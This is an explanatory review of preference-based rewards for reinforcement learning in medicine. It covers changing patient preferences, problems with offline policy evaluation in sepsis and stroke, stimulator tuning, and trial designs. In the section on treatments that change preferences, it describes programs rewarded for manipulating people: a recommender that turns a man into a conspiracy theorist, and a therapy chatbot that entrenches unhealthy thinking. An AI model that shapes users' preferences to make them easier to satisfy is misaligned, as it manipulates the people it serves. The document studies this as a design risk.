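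A program can reduce this problem by giving older answers less weight. Suppose a patient answers once a month, and her answers indicate an efficacy weight of 0.8 for 12 months and then 0.3 for three months. The plain average is 0.70, so the program still chooses the intense treatment. If each month's answer counts 70% as much as the next month's, the average is 0.47, and the program switches to the mild one. However, the weighted average is less precise, with as much random error as a plain average of about six answers instead of 15.

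*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulates people whose preferences change suddenly while a program is choosing questions for them. When the change came after ten questions, a program that picked informative questions regained its accuracy advantage over one that picked questions at random within about ten more questions. That is quick, but only ten answers were outdated. Accuracy also fell less when the new preferences were more consistent with the old ones.

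Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent choices more weight when a person's preferences have really changed, and using methods that tolerate errors when the apparent change is noise. Choosing between these approaches requires telling real change from noise. For end-of-life care, Murali and colleagues would prepare patients and families to make decisions when they arise, rather than rely on wishes recorded in advance.

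### What a richer state can absorb

A program doesn't need to detect a change in preferences if the records already show what causes it. Suppose every patient puts a weight of 0.8 on efficacy while a cure is possible and 0.3 afterward. If the state includes whether the disease is curable, the reward can use the right weight in each case, and Q-learning works as before. A reward whose weights depend on time alone, such as 0.8 for the first six months and 0.3 after that, works only if all patients' priorities change on the same schedule.

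Preferences sometimes change because of past events. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) describes reward machines, which keep track of the relevant history, such as one that rewards eating dessert only after the main course. A medical version could lower the weight on efficacy after two failed rounds of chemotherapy, even if the patient's current measurements match those of someone who has had none. However, defining states in more detail leaves fewer patients in each. If the AI Clinician's 750 states also distinguished three levels of preference, there would be 2,250 states, with a third as many patients in each on average. Hospital records would also have to include preferences, which they rarely do.

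*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that adding the whole history to the state can turn a task in which a person's preferences change into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the same best policies. This requires a rule, which the theorem doesn't provide, that gives each complete trajectory a single value, taking into account how the person's preferences changed along the way.

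Some changes in what a patient wants arguably shouldn't count as changes in the reward. A person who refuses breakfast because she has just eaten probably has the same preferences as before, and the state can record that she has eaten. Much of the shift from cure to comfort may be similar. A patient may say today that she would want comfort if her cancer became incurable, and then want that when it does.

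Before labor, a woman may have a view on what her doctors should do if she is in severe pain, and during labor she may hold the opposite view. Adding pain to the state doesn't resolve this, because both views concern the same treatment in the same state. Adding information to the state can account for a change in preference only if the earlier and later preferences agree on what to do in each state. When they disagree, someone has to decide which preference to follow.

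### Treatments that change what patients want

The choice becomes harder when treatment affects preferences. To describe this, Carroll and colleagues add the person's current preferences, θ, to the usual model. An action now changes both the state and θ, and each possible θ has its own reward function. If no policy is best under all of these reward functions, the mathematics alone doesn't determine which policy is optimal.

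In the earlier example, the intense and mild treatments are each given for two stages. The patient initially puts a weight of 0.8 on efficacy. If she receives the intense treatment, the first stage exhausts her, and the weight she puts on efficacy falls to 0.3 for the second. If she receives the mild treatment, it stays at 0.8.

| Weight used to judge both stages | Intense | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 16.8 | 12.4 |
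| At the time of each stage | 12.8 | 12.4 |
| At the end | 8.8 | 12.4 |

The first two rules choose the intense treatment, and the third chooses the mild one. But whichever treatment the patient receives, she ends up wishing she had received the other. After the intense treatment, her weight is 0.3, and she values that treatment at 8.8 and the mild one at 13.4. After the mild treatment, her weight is 0.8, and she values that treatment at 12.4 and the intense one at 16.8. The last row of the table compares scores from two sets of preferences, which makes sense only if a point means the same under both.

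Carroll and colleagues examine eight rules, including these three, and find problems with all of them. Using the preferences from before treatment can prevent worthwhile change. In their example, a therapy chatbot learns its reward at the start from a man who endorses unhealthy thought patterns, and it continues to encourage those patterns. Using the preferences at each step can reward a program for changing the person, because a low reward now can lead to higher rewards later if the person's preferences become easier to satisfy. If only the final preferences are used, the program avoids even the low reward at the start.

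Medical methods can have the same weaknesses. A single questionnaire before treatment corresponds to the first rule, APP-RL's repeated questionnaires to the second, and a satisfaction survey at the end to the third. APP-RL can credit a drug for shifting a patient's weights, as described earlier, and a satisfaction survey would favor a sedative that left patients content with poor health. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* notes a related risk for groups, whose members may be easier for an AI system to satisfy if their preferences become more alike.

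A shorter planning horizon removes some of a program's incentives to change people. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI personal trainer that can encourage a tired woman to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, encouragement earns a reward of −100 and leaving her alone earns 10. Once encouragement has energized her, further encouragement earns 100. Constant encouragement therefore earns less than leaving her alone over two steps (0 versus 20) but more over three (100 versus 30), so a program that plans only two steps ahead leaves her alone. But chemotherapy may take months to show its benefit, so a program with such a short horizon couldn't plan it.

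In this example, many people would want the trainer to encourage her. The same numbers describe another example, in which a program turns a man into a conspiracy theorist who then wants more conspiracy content. The two problems are mathematically identical, but most people would object to the second. A reward function therefore can't distinguish helpful influence from manipulation unless it includes more information, such as what the person agreed to beforehand. This matters in psychiatry because therapy for addiction or depression often aims to change what a patient wants, so banning any influence on preferences would also rule out the therapy.

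One of Carroll and colleagues' eight rules allows a policy to influence a person's preferences only if it does at least as well as doing nothing under every preference the person could come to have. In addition, no other policy that passes this test may dominate it. In the two-stage example, suppose that no treatment scores 2 on efficacy and 8 on tolerability. Its total is 6.4 when the weight on efficacy is 0.8 and 12.4 when the weight is 0.3. The mild treatment passes, with totals of 12.4 and 13.4, but the intense one fails because it scores only 8.8 at the lower weight. If no treatment scored 9 on tolerability, its total at the lower weight would be 13.8, and the mild treatment would fail too. Under the rule, nobody would then be treated, even patients who start out strongly in favor of treatment. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may often be this cautious.

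### Whether the earlier or the later preference should govern

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes, as one of its criteria, that people should still support what happened when they look back with their final preferences. It argues that satisfying an immediate wish can lead to regret, while something that feels burdensome at the time may later win approval. Carroll and colleagues had already objected to judging by final preferences, because a program could win approval by changing the person instead of helping her. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the result depends on when the person looks back, and mentions judging over a longer period as an alternative.

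Another problem with asking patients to judge a treatment in hindsight is that only survivors can answer. If an intense treatment cures half of patients and kills the rest, everyone who answers a survey a year later may be glad to have had it. A reward based on their answers would need a separate penalty for death, and someone would have to choose its size.

People use advance directives to record their wishes for a time when they can't decide, and these directives give authority to the earlier preference. The instability that Murali and colleagues found is a reason to review them often. It doesn't show that the later preference deserves more authority, particularly if that preference comes from a temporary state such as depression or a misunderstanding of the prognosis.

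A compromise is to follow what the person would want if she were better informed. This works for the patients who moved toward aggressive care because they misjudged their prognosis. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Carroll co-wrote, points out that it doesn't help when a well-informed person's values change. The paper also discusses people who adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. For example, a patient may stop asking for pain relief because nobody ever provides it, and a program that accepted her lower expectations would also leave her pain untreated.

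Keswani and colleagues would choose between earlier and later preferences based on why they changed. That seems right for fatigue or inattention, where hardly anyone would defend the later answer. It is less helpful for childbirth, where the cause is obvious but people still disagree about its significance. Preferences before and after labor agree, which suggests that the preference during labor is a temporary exception, but it is also the only one a woman expresses while feeling the pain.

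Patients could also say in advance which of their preferences should govern. Carroll and colleagues' model can't directly represent such wishes, and they suggest extending it so that a reward function can also judge changes in preferences. If a woman can decide for herself, her doctor needs her consent at the time, whatever she answered on an earlier questionnaire. The choice of which preferences to follow matters more for a program that learns its reward from many women's past answers. If some women answered before labor, some during it and some afterward, the designer has to decide how much weight to give each group.

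## Whether preference-based rewards have been shown to improve treatment

Skeptics doubt that hospital records can show that any reward, preference-based or not, leads to better treatment. They consider missing information about patients and weak evaluation bigger obstacles than the choice of reward.

### Same reward, different treatments

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) used the records of 19,275 patients with sepsis and a reward that depended only on survival. Its coauthors included Komorowski and Celi, who also worked on the AI Clinician.

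In one experiment, researchers sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups and learned a policy that treated each group as a state. They then repeated this four times with the same reward, changing only the random starting point of the sorting. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%, while picking at random among the 25 treatments would give 4%. Some of these disagreements may be between doses of nearly equal value.

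The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treat these patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The records contain almost no similar patients who went untreated, so the program could overestimate how well patients would do without treatment. Another program controlled only the decision to insert a breathing tube, and it recommended tubes much more often than doctors did. It no longer did so when it could also choose fluids and vasopressors. The first error came from gaps in the data and the second from the limited choice of treatments, so a better account of what patients want would not have fixed either.

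### How importance sampling works

Researchers often evaluate a policy by importance sampling, which relies on recorded patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. Suppose 100 patients are in the same state, and a new policy would give all of them a vasopressor now and again at the next step. Their doctors start the drug in 20% of such patients and continue it in half of those. The calculation has three steps:

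1. At each step, divide the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment by the probability that the doctors would. For a patient who received the drug twice, the ratios are 1/0.2 = 5 and 1/0.5 = 2.
2. Multiply the ratios to get the patient's weight, here 10. Patients who received anything else have a weight of 0, because the new policy would never have treated them that way.
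3. Multiply each patient's return by the weight, add up the results and divide by the number of patients.

On average, 10 of the 100 patients receive the drug twice. If 8 of them survive, the estimated survival is 10 × 8 / 100 = 0.80. But by chance, 14 patients might receive it twice and 12 of them might survive, which gives an impossible estimate of 10 × 12 / 100 = 1.20. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, which gives 120/140 = 0.86. This keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 but introduces some bias.

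When treatment is long, very few patients receive what a policy recommends at every step. Suppose a policy recommends one treatment per state and agrees with doctors half of the time, independently at each step. The probability that it agrees at all 18 steps of a 72-hour record is 0.5¹⁸, or about 1 in 262,000. If all 25,370 stays in the study by Tan and colleagues lasted 18 steps, the expected number that match the policy throughout would be about 0.1. For 100 stays to match, the policy would have to agree with doctors about 74% of the time at each step.

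In practice, agreement isn't independent across steps, and many stays are shorter, so Gottesman and colleagues found some matches. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always gave the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

The few patients whose treatment matches a policy can also be unusual. In one weighted estimate, a policy of never treating anyone appeared best, because the only patients who matched it were well enough to need neither drug.

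A model of how patients respond can replace the missing matches, but it introduces errors. The model's estimate of the learned policy's value was 70, on a scale where the doctors' policy was worth about 30 and saving every patient would be worth about 50. Doubly robust methods combine such a model with importance sampling. The learned policy seemed better than the doctors' under one of these methods, but that advantage disappeared without the model.

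Some researchers avoid these methods and plot mortality against the difference between the doctor's dose and the recommended one. If mortality is lowest where the two agree, they count this in the policy's favor. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for a learned policy, random doses and no treatment, and mortality was lowest at zero difference in all three. Sicker patients receive higher doses, which is enough to produce this pattern. Tan and colleagues refine the method with regressions, but these correct only partly for severity. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* likewise notes that patients whose care agreed with its learned policy may simply have been better managed.

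Gottesman and colleagues advise keeping a policy close to what doctors already do and letting it recommend several treatments per state, which gives more patients a weight above zero when the policy is evaluated. Researchers can then evaluate small improvements, but not a radically different way of treating sepsis.

### When random doses beat the doctors

In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) extended this criticism with 17,550 evaluations on sepsis records. They compared four reinforcement learning policies, one policy that imitated doctors, and five simple rules, such as giving random doses or no drugs. The table shows some of the results for a reward based on the early-warning score NEWS2. Higher results are better. DQN is a standard form of deep Q-learning, and CQL is a more cautious one.

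| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| DQN | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| CQL | −4.10 | −0.71 |

The doctors' actual return was −4.39. Random doses appear to do better than the doctors by both methods. The doubly robust method estimates a far higher return than the doctors' for every policy, including maximum doses for everyone. It also gives the policy that imitates doctors a return of −0.36, although a good imitation should score about the same as the doctors. The DQN result would look like a large improvement if it were the only one reported.

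The best method also changed with the reward. DQN came first most often with NEWS2, and CQL did with survival. With the reward based on organ failure and lactate, imitating doctors came first more often than any reinforcement learning policy. This could mean that the reward matters a great deal, or that each reward causes different errors in the evaluation. Luo and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. The biggest errors were concentrated among the highest value estimates with the two rewards that give large points for survival, but not with NEWS2.

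The researchers tested only one dataset and still see promise in reinforcement learning for some patients. In one subgroup whose risk of death was falling quickly, CQL had an estimated return of −1.90, compared with −3.01 for imitation. But this was one of 12 subgroups, and the estimate came from the same kind of method that had favored random doses.

### Gaps in the records and severity in the reward

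Choudhary and colleagues used hospital records to build ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark that simulates an intensive care unit and has a fixed reward. It has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, but doctors used only 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations of state and treatment often enough for the simulation to estimate their effects. For the other 15,587, the simulation uses the average effect of the common treatments in the same state.

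Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, replaced this assumption with the worst case, in which every rare treatment kills the patient. Survival fell from 78% to 1% under random doses and from 78% to 42% under the estimated doctors' policy. If rare treatments instead worked as well as possible, random doses could save 99.7% of patients, and the records can't rule out any of these figures.

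Alif and colleagues count a comparison between two policies as settled only if the same policy wins whatever effects the rare treatments have. Only 6.6% of pairs in which at least one policy uses rare treatments met this standard. The benchmark can rank policies that avoid rare treatments because each has a single value. Even so, when Alif and colleagues repeated the test on simulators with known answers and estimated the effects of common treatments from limited data, about one in ten settled comparisons was wrong.

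The reward can also make confounding worse. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied drugs that prevent blood clots in 44,894 Korean stroke patients, with one decision in the acute phase and another at discharge. The reward depended mainly on disability after three months. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated the learned policy's value to be 0.0069 higher than that of the doctors' policy. When the reward also penalized early worsening, the estimated gain was 0.0101, with an apparent p-value of 0.0002.

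Disability after a stroke depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Rhee therefore predicted each patient's disability from information available before treatment and based the reward on the difference between actual and predicted disability. After the same correction to the penalty for early worsening, the gain fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. The original gain equaled only about 0.06 points on the seven-level disability scale.

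The correction is best read as a test of the evaluation. Subtracting a prediction based only on the patient's starting condition changes every policy's true value by the same amount, as reward shaping does, so it can't change how much better one policy is than another. If the estimated gain shrinks, either the estimates were wrong or the program learned a different policy. The three-month comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correction, because the corrected formula also omits a separate penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery. In the one-year comparison, the final rewards differed only in whether the prediction was subtracted, and the estimated gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

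Rewards learned from comparisons need the same test. A discharge summary describes both how ill the patient was and how well treatment went. Tan and colleagues could predict each summary's score from the patient's condition on arrival, then learn the reward from the difference between the actual and predicted scores. If their policy's apparent advantage in recovery then disappeared, that advantage probably came from how ill the patients were.

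*Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) argues that frequent rewards tied to a disease's mechanism are the main defense against policies that exploit a badly chosen goal. It also predicts that policies for chronic diseases will be easier to evaluate than policies for sepsis, because decisions and measurable outcomes are more frequent. Gottesman and colleagues likewise contrast sepsis with diabetes, where a policy can be rewarded at every step for keeping blood sugar in range. Frequent outcomes make estimates less noisy, but they don't show why a doctor chose one treatment over another.

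Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, treats the two problems as successive steps. Researchers first have to justify the goal, then show that the data can support a comparison, before they estimate a policy's value or try it on patients. If small changes in the reward's weights lead to very different policies, Zhao regards the goal as unsettled, and learning the reward from preferences doesn't remove the need to choose one. This seems better than treating either problem as the only one. Nobody can tell from records whether a preference-based reward helps, mainly because of the evaluation problem, but even perfect evaluation would lead to the wrong treatment if it measured an outcome the patient cared little about.

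### Comparing policies trained on different rewards

A policy's score on its own reward can't show whether that reward was a good choice. For example, if policy 1 learned from a reward of 100 points for each survivor, and policy 2 from a reward of 50 points for each survivor plus 10 for each day without organ support, their scores would measure different things and couldn't show which reward was better.

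| | Survival | Average days without organ support | Survival reward | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 85% | 4 | 85 | 82.5 |
| Policy 2 | 84% | 5 | 84 | 92 |

Each policy scores highest under its own reward. Comparing policy 1's 85 with policy 2's 92 is meaningless, because halving every number in the mixed reward would cut policy 2's score to 46 without changing any treatment. Tan and colleagues call such comparisons "ill-posed."

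Comparing a policy with doctors has a similar weakness when only the policy was trained on the reward used to score them. In *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026), a sepsis policy scores −5.33 and doctors score −5.59 on such a reward, the negative of the next SOFA score. The difference provides little evidence about other outcomes.

Researchers can instead judge all the policies by the same clinical outcomes, as Tan and colleagues did. This can reveal differences that matter to patients, such as a faster recovery with equal survival. But someone still has to choose the outcomes and decide what to do if they conflict. Estimates from past records also have all the problems described above.

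Another option is to convert each policy's return into a clinical outcome. *DeepEN* (2025), a system for tube feeding in intensive care, uses past patients to plot mortality against return, then reads off the mortality at a policy's estimated return. Mortality is easier to understand than a return. However, the plot describes patients whom doctors treated. If a new policy raises the return by improving a laboratory value that has no effect on survival, the plot will still predict fewer deaths. Researchers could also score every policy on one common reward. This would put the policies on the same scale but favor those trained on similar rewards.

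In a simulator, researchers can measure how many patients survive under each policy. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses a sepsis simulator with a known goal, so researchers can check whether a method recovers that goal and how many comparisons it needs. These tests don't establish whether real patients share the goal or respond to treatment as the simulated ones do.

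Clinicians could also rank the policies' recommendations for the same patient without knowing which policy produced them. This would expose absurd advice, such as no treatment for a patient in severe shock, and show which policy better reflects clinicians' values, but not which treatment works. Clinicians may prefer recommendations that resemble their usual practice, and their rankings would reveal little about patients' values unless patients take part.

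Comparing complete trajectories by counting wins can hide a rare but large benefit. Xu, Wang and colleagues, in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, compare a policy that earns a reward of 1 in 10% of cases and 0 otherwise with one that always earns 0.01. The first has ten times the average reward but loses 90% of comparisons. In medicine, the first policy might mean giving a drug that cures one patient in ten but leaves the rest with slightly worse symptoms than the alternative would.

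### Tuning stimulators by comparison

Researchers have tested pairwise comparisons with patients as a way to tune electrical stimulators. After a spinal cord injury, electrodes over the spinal cord can restore some movement, but someone has to choose the electrodes, frequency, pulse width and strength. *Correlational Dueling Bandits with Application to Clinical Treatment in Large Decision Spaces* (2017) describes a program that repeatedly compares two settings and uses the results to choose which to try next. It assumes that similar settings have similar effects, so each comparison also provides information about untried settings. In clinical experiments, the program performed no worse than specialist physicians, which is encouraging but doesn't show that it improves on their treatment.

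*Epidural stimulation restores muscle synergies by modulating neural drives* describes how patients in the E-STAND study, who had complete spinal cord injuries, chose their stimulation settings at home. Over the first three clinic sessions, researchers chose the electrodes based on patients' movements and muscle signals. In each of the next eight sessions, they programmed 15 combinations of frequency and pulse width. Patients used one combination per day and said each evening whether it was better than the previous day's. The researchers used machine learning to turn these answers into a map of each patient's preferences. Fifteen settings form 105 pairs, and the daily comparisons cover only 14 of them, so the map depends on similar settings having similar effects.

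Two related methods deal with this shortage of comparisons. Zhao, Ahmadi and colleagues (2021) used Bayesian preference learning to personalize the settings in *Optimization of Spinal Cord Stimulation Using Bayesian Preference Learning and Its Validation*. *Batch Bayesian optimization design for optimizing a neurostimulator* updates its estimates after each group of settings and uses them to choose the next group. *Telefitting Spinal Cord Stimulation (SCS) for Pain* tested whether doctors could personalize stimulation remotely in ten patients with chronic back pain, and included pain scores among its outcomes. A study this small can show that remote tuning is feasible, but it can't reliably show that one way of tuning is better than another.

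*Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease* proposes preference-based tuning as a future step. Patients may notice side effects that are hard to measure. Slow movement and tremor respond within minutes, so with four minutes for the stimulation to take effect and one minute to measure each symptom, a patient could try about ten settings in an hour. Walking takes an hour to respond, so the patient could try only one setting in that time.

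Comparisons suit stimulators because the same patient can try both settings, feel the difference and switch back. Each patient is her own control, so differences in severity between patients can't distort the result. Doctors can't return a sepsis patient to her earlier condition and try another dose. Stimulators have a milder version of this problem, because a bad night may affect how a patient rates the next day's setting. A daily preference can also miss benefits that build up over months of rehabilitation.

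### Prospective trials and their rewards

Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, report a much larger test of reinforcement learning, though with a numeric reward. They enrolled 13,463 American Fitbit users and randomly assigned them to receive no extra messages, random messages, messages based on a questionnaire, or messages chosen by a learning program. Each day, the program picked one of six themes, such as planning or social opportunity, and sent the message in the morning or afternoon. Its reward was the relative change in steps over the next 24 hours:

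r = (steps after the message − usual steps) / usual steps

If someone who usually takes 5,000 steps takes 5,500 after a message, the program receives a reward of 0.1. The main analysis included 7,711 people. The table shows how many more daily steps the reinforcement learning group gained than each of the other groups.

| Comparison group | After 1 month | After 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| No extra messages | 296 | 210 |
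| Random messages | 218 | Not significant |
| Messages based on a questionnaire | 238 | Not significant |

The main outcome was the change after two months. At that point, the learning program still did better than no messages, but the trial did not show that it did better than choosing messages at random. The analysis left out more than 40% of the people enrolled, and 86% of those included were women.

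The questionnaire group is most relevant to preference-based methods. At the start, these participants answered questions about what kept them from exercising and when they wanted messages, and the program used those answers for 60 days. They did no better than the group that received random messages. Lee and colleagues suggest that answers given once can't reflect daily changes in people's circumstances. But the questionnaire didn't cover how people would trade one outcome against another, so this is only indirect evidence about methods that estimate patients' weights.

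Earlier trials of reinforcement learning for physical activity, including HeartSteps and DIAMANTE, had tens to hundreds of participants. In stroke rehabilitation, *Machine learning-based adaptive personalization in virtual reality stroke rehabilitation* reviews eight studies that used reinforcement learning to adjust the difficulty of exercises. In one, a therapist defined the reward, and the program moved the targets according to how the patient moved. In another, the area patients could reach in the virtual exercise grew by 97% over 20 sessions. Patients also practiced during those sessions, so a before-and-after comparison can't show how much the program contributed.

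The evidence for drug treatment is weaker. Zhao says prospective evaluations in healthcare are scarce, and *Beyond Prediction* (2025) says that testing policies on patients in real time is rarely feasible because of the risk. The cancer examples in *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* include chemotherapy dosing for simulated patients and radiotherapy schedules learned from simulated tumors. None of the patient studies described here compares a preference-based reward with a numeric one for the same treatment, so they can't show whether preference-based rewards are better.

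### A trial that would isolate the reward

Tan and colleagues have already done the first part of such a trial by training policies with the same records and algorithm but different rewards. For sepsis, one reward could be based only on survival and another on patients' comparisons of possible outcomes. Both policies should choose only among treatments that doctors have often used in similar patients.

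Researchers would first have to check that the reward makes a consistent difference. In the experiment by Gottesman and colleagues, policies trained on the same reward agreed only 26% of the time. If two policies trained on different rewards also agreed 26% of the time, the reward might not be the cause of their disagreement. Training several policies on each reward would show whether policies disagree more when their rewards differ. The researchers could then run the policies in a hospital, recording their advice without showing it to doctors.

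The trial itself would randomly assign patients to three groups, in which their doctors would see advice from the survival policy, advice from the preference-based policy or no advice. Doctors could reject the advice, and the researchers would record how often they did. The main analysis would compare patients by assigned group, even if their doctors rejected the advice, because doctors may reject advice most often for their sickest patients.

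The two policies will often recommend the same treatment, and outcomes in those patients provide no evidence about the reward. Suppose one policy would lower mortality from 15% to 13% among patients for whom the policies disagree. A trial of only those patients would need about 4,700 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the policies disagreed for only half of the patients and the trial included everyone, the average difference would be one percentage point, and each group would need more than 19,000 patients. It would therefore be better to randomize patients at the first decision on which the policies disagree.

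The researchers would have to choose the outcomes before the trial, or they could pick whichever ones favored their preferred reward. Survival at 90 days, days without organ support and quality of life after six months would cover what both sides care about. They would also need a rule for conflicting results, such as accepting the preference-based policy if it improves quality of life and lowers survival by no more than one percentage point. That limit is a trade-off between survival and quality of life, so patients should help set it.

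It would be safer to start with a trial of exercise messages. Lee and colleagues let participants give each message a thumbs up or down, but the program's reward was based only on steps. In the new trial, one group could use a program that maximizes steps, while the other uses a program that asks participants which of two weeks they preferred and learns from their answers. Both programs would use the same messages and algorithm, and the researchers would compare the groups' steps, well-being and willingness to continue.
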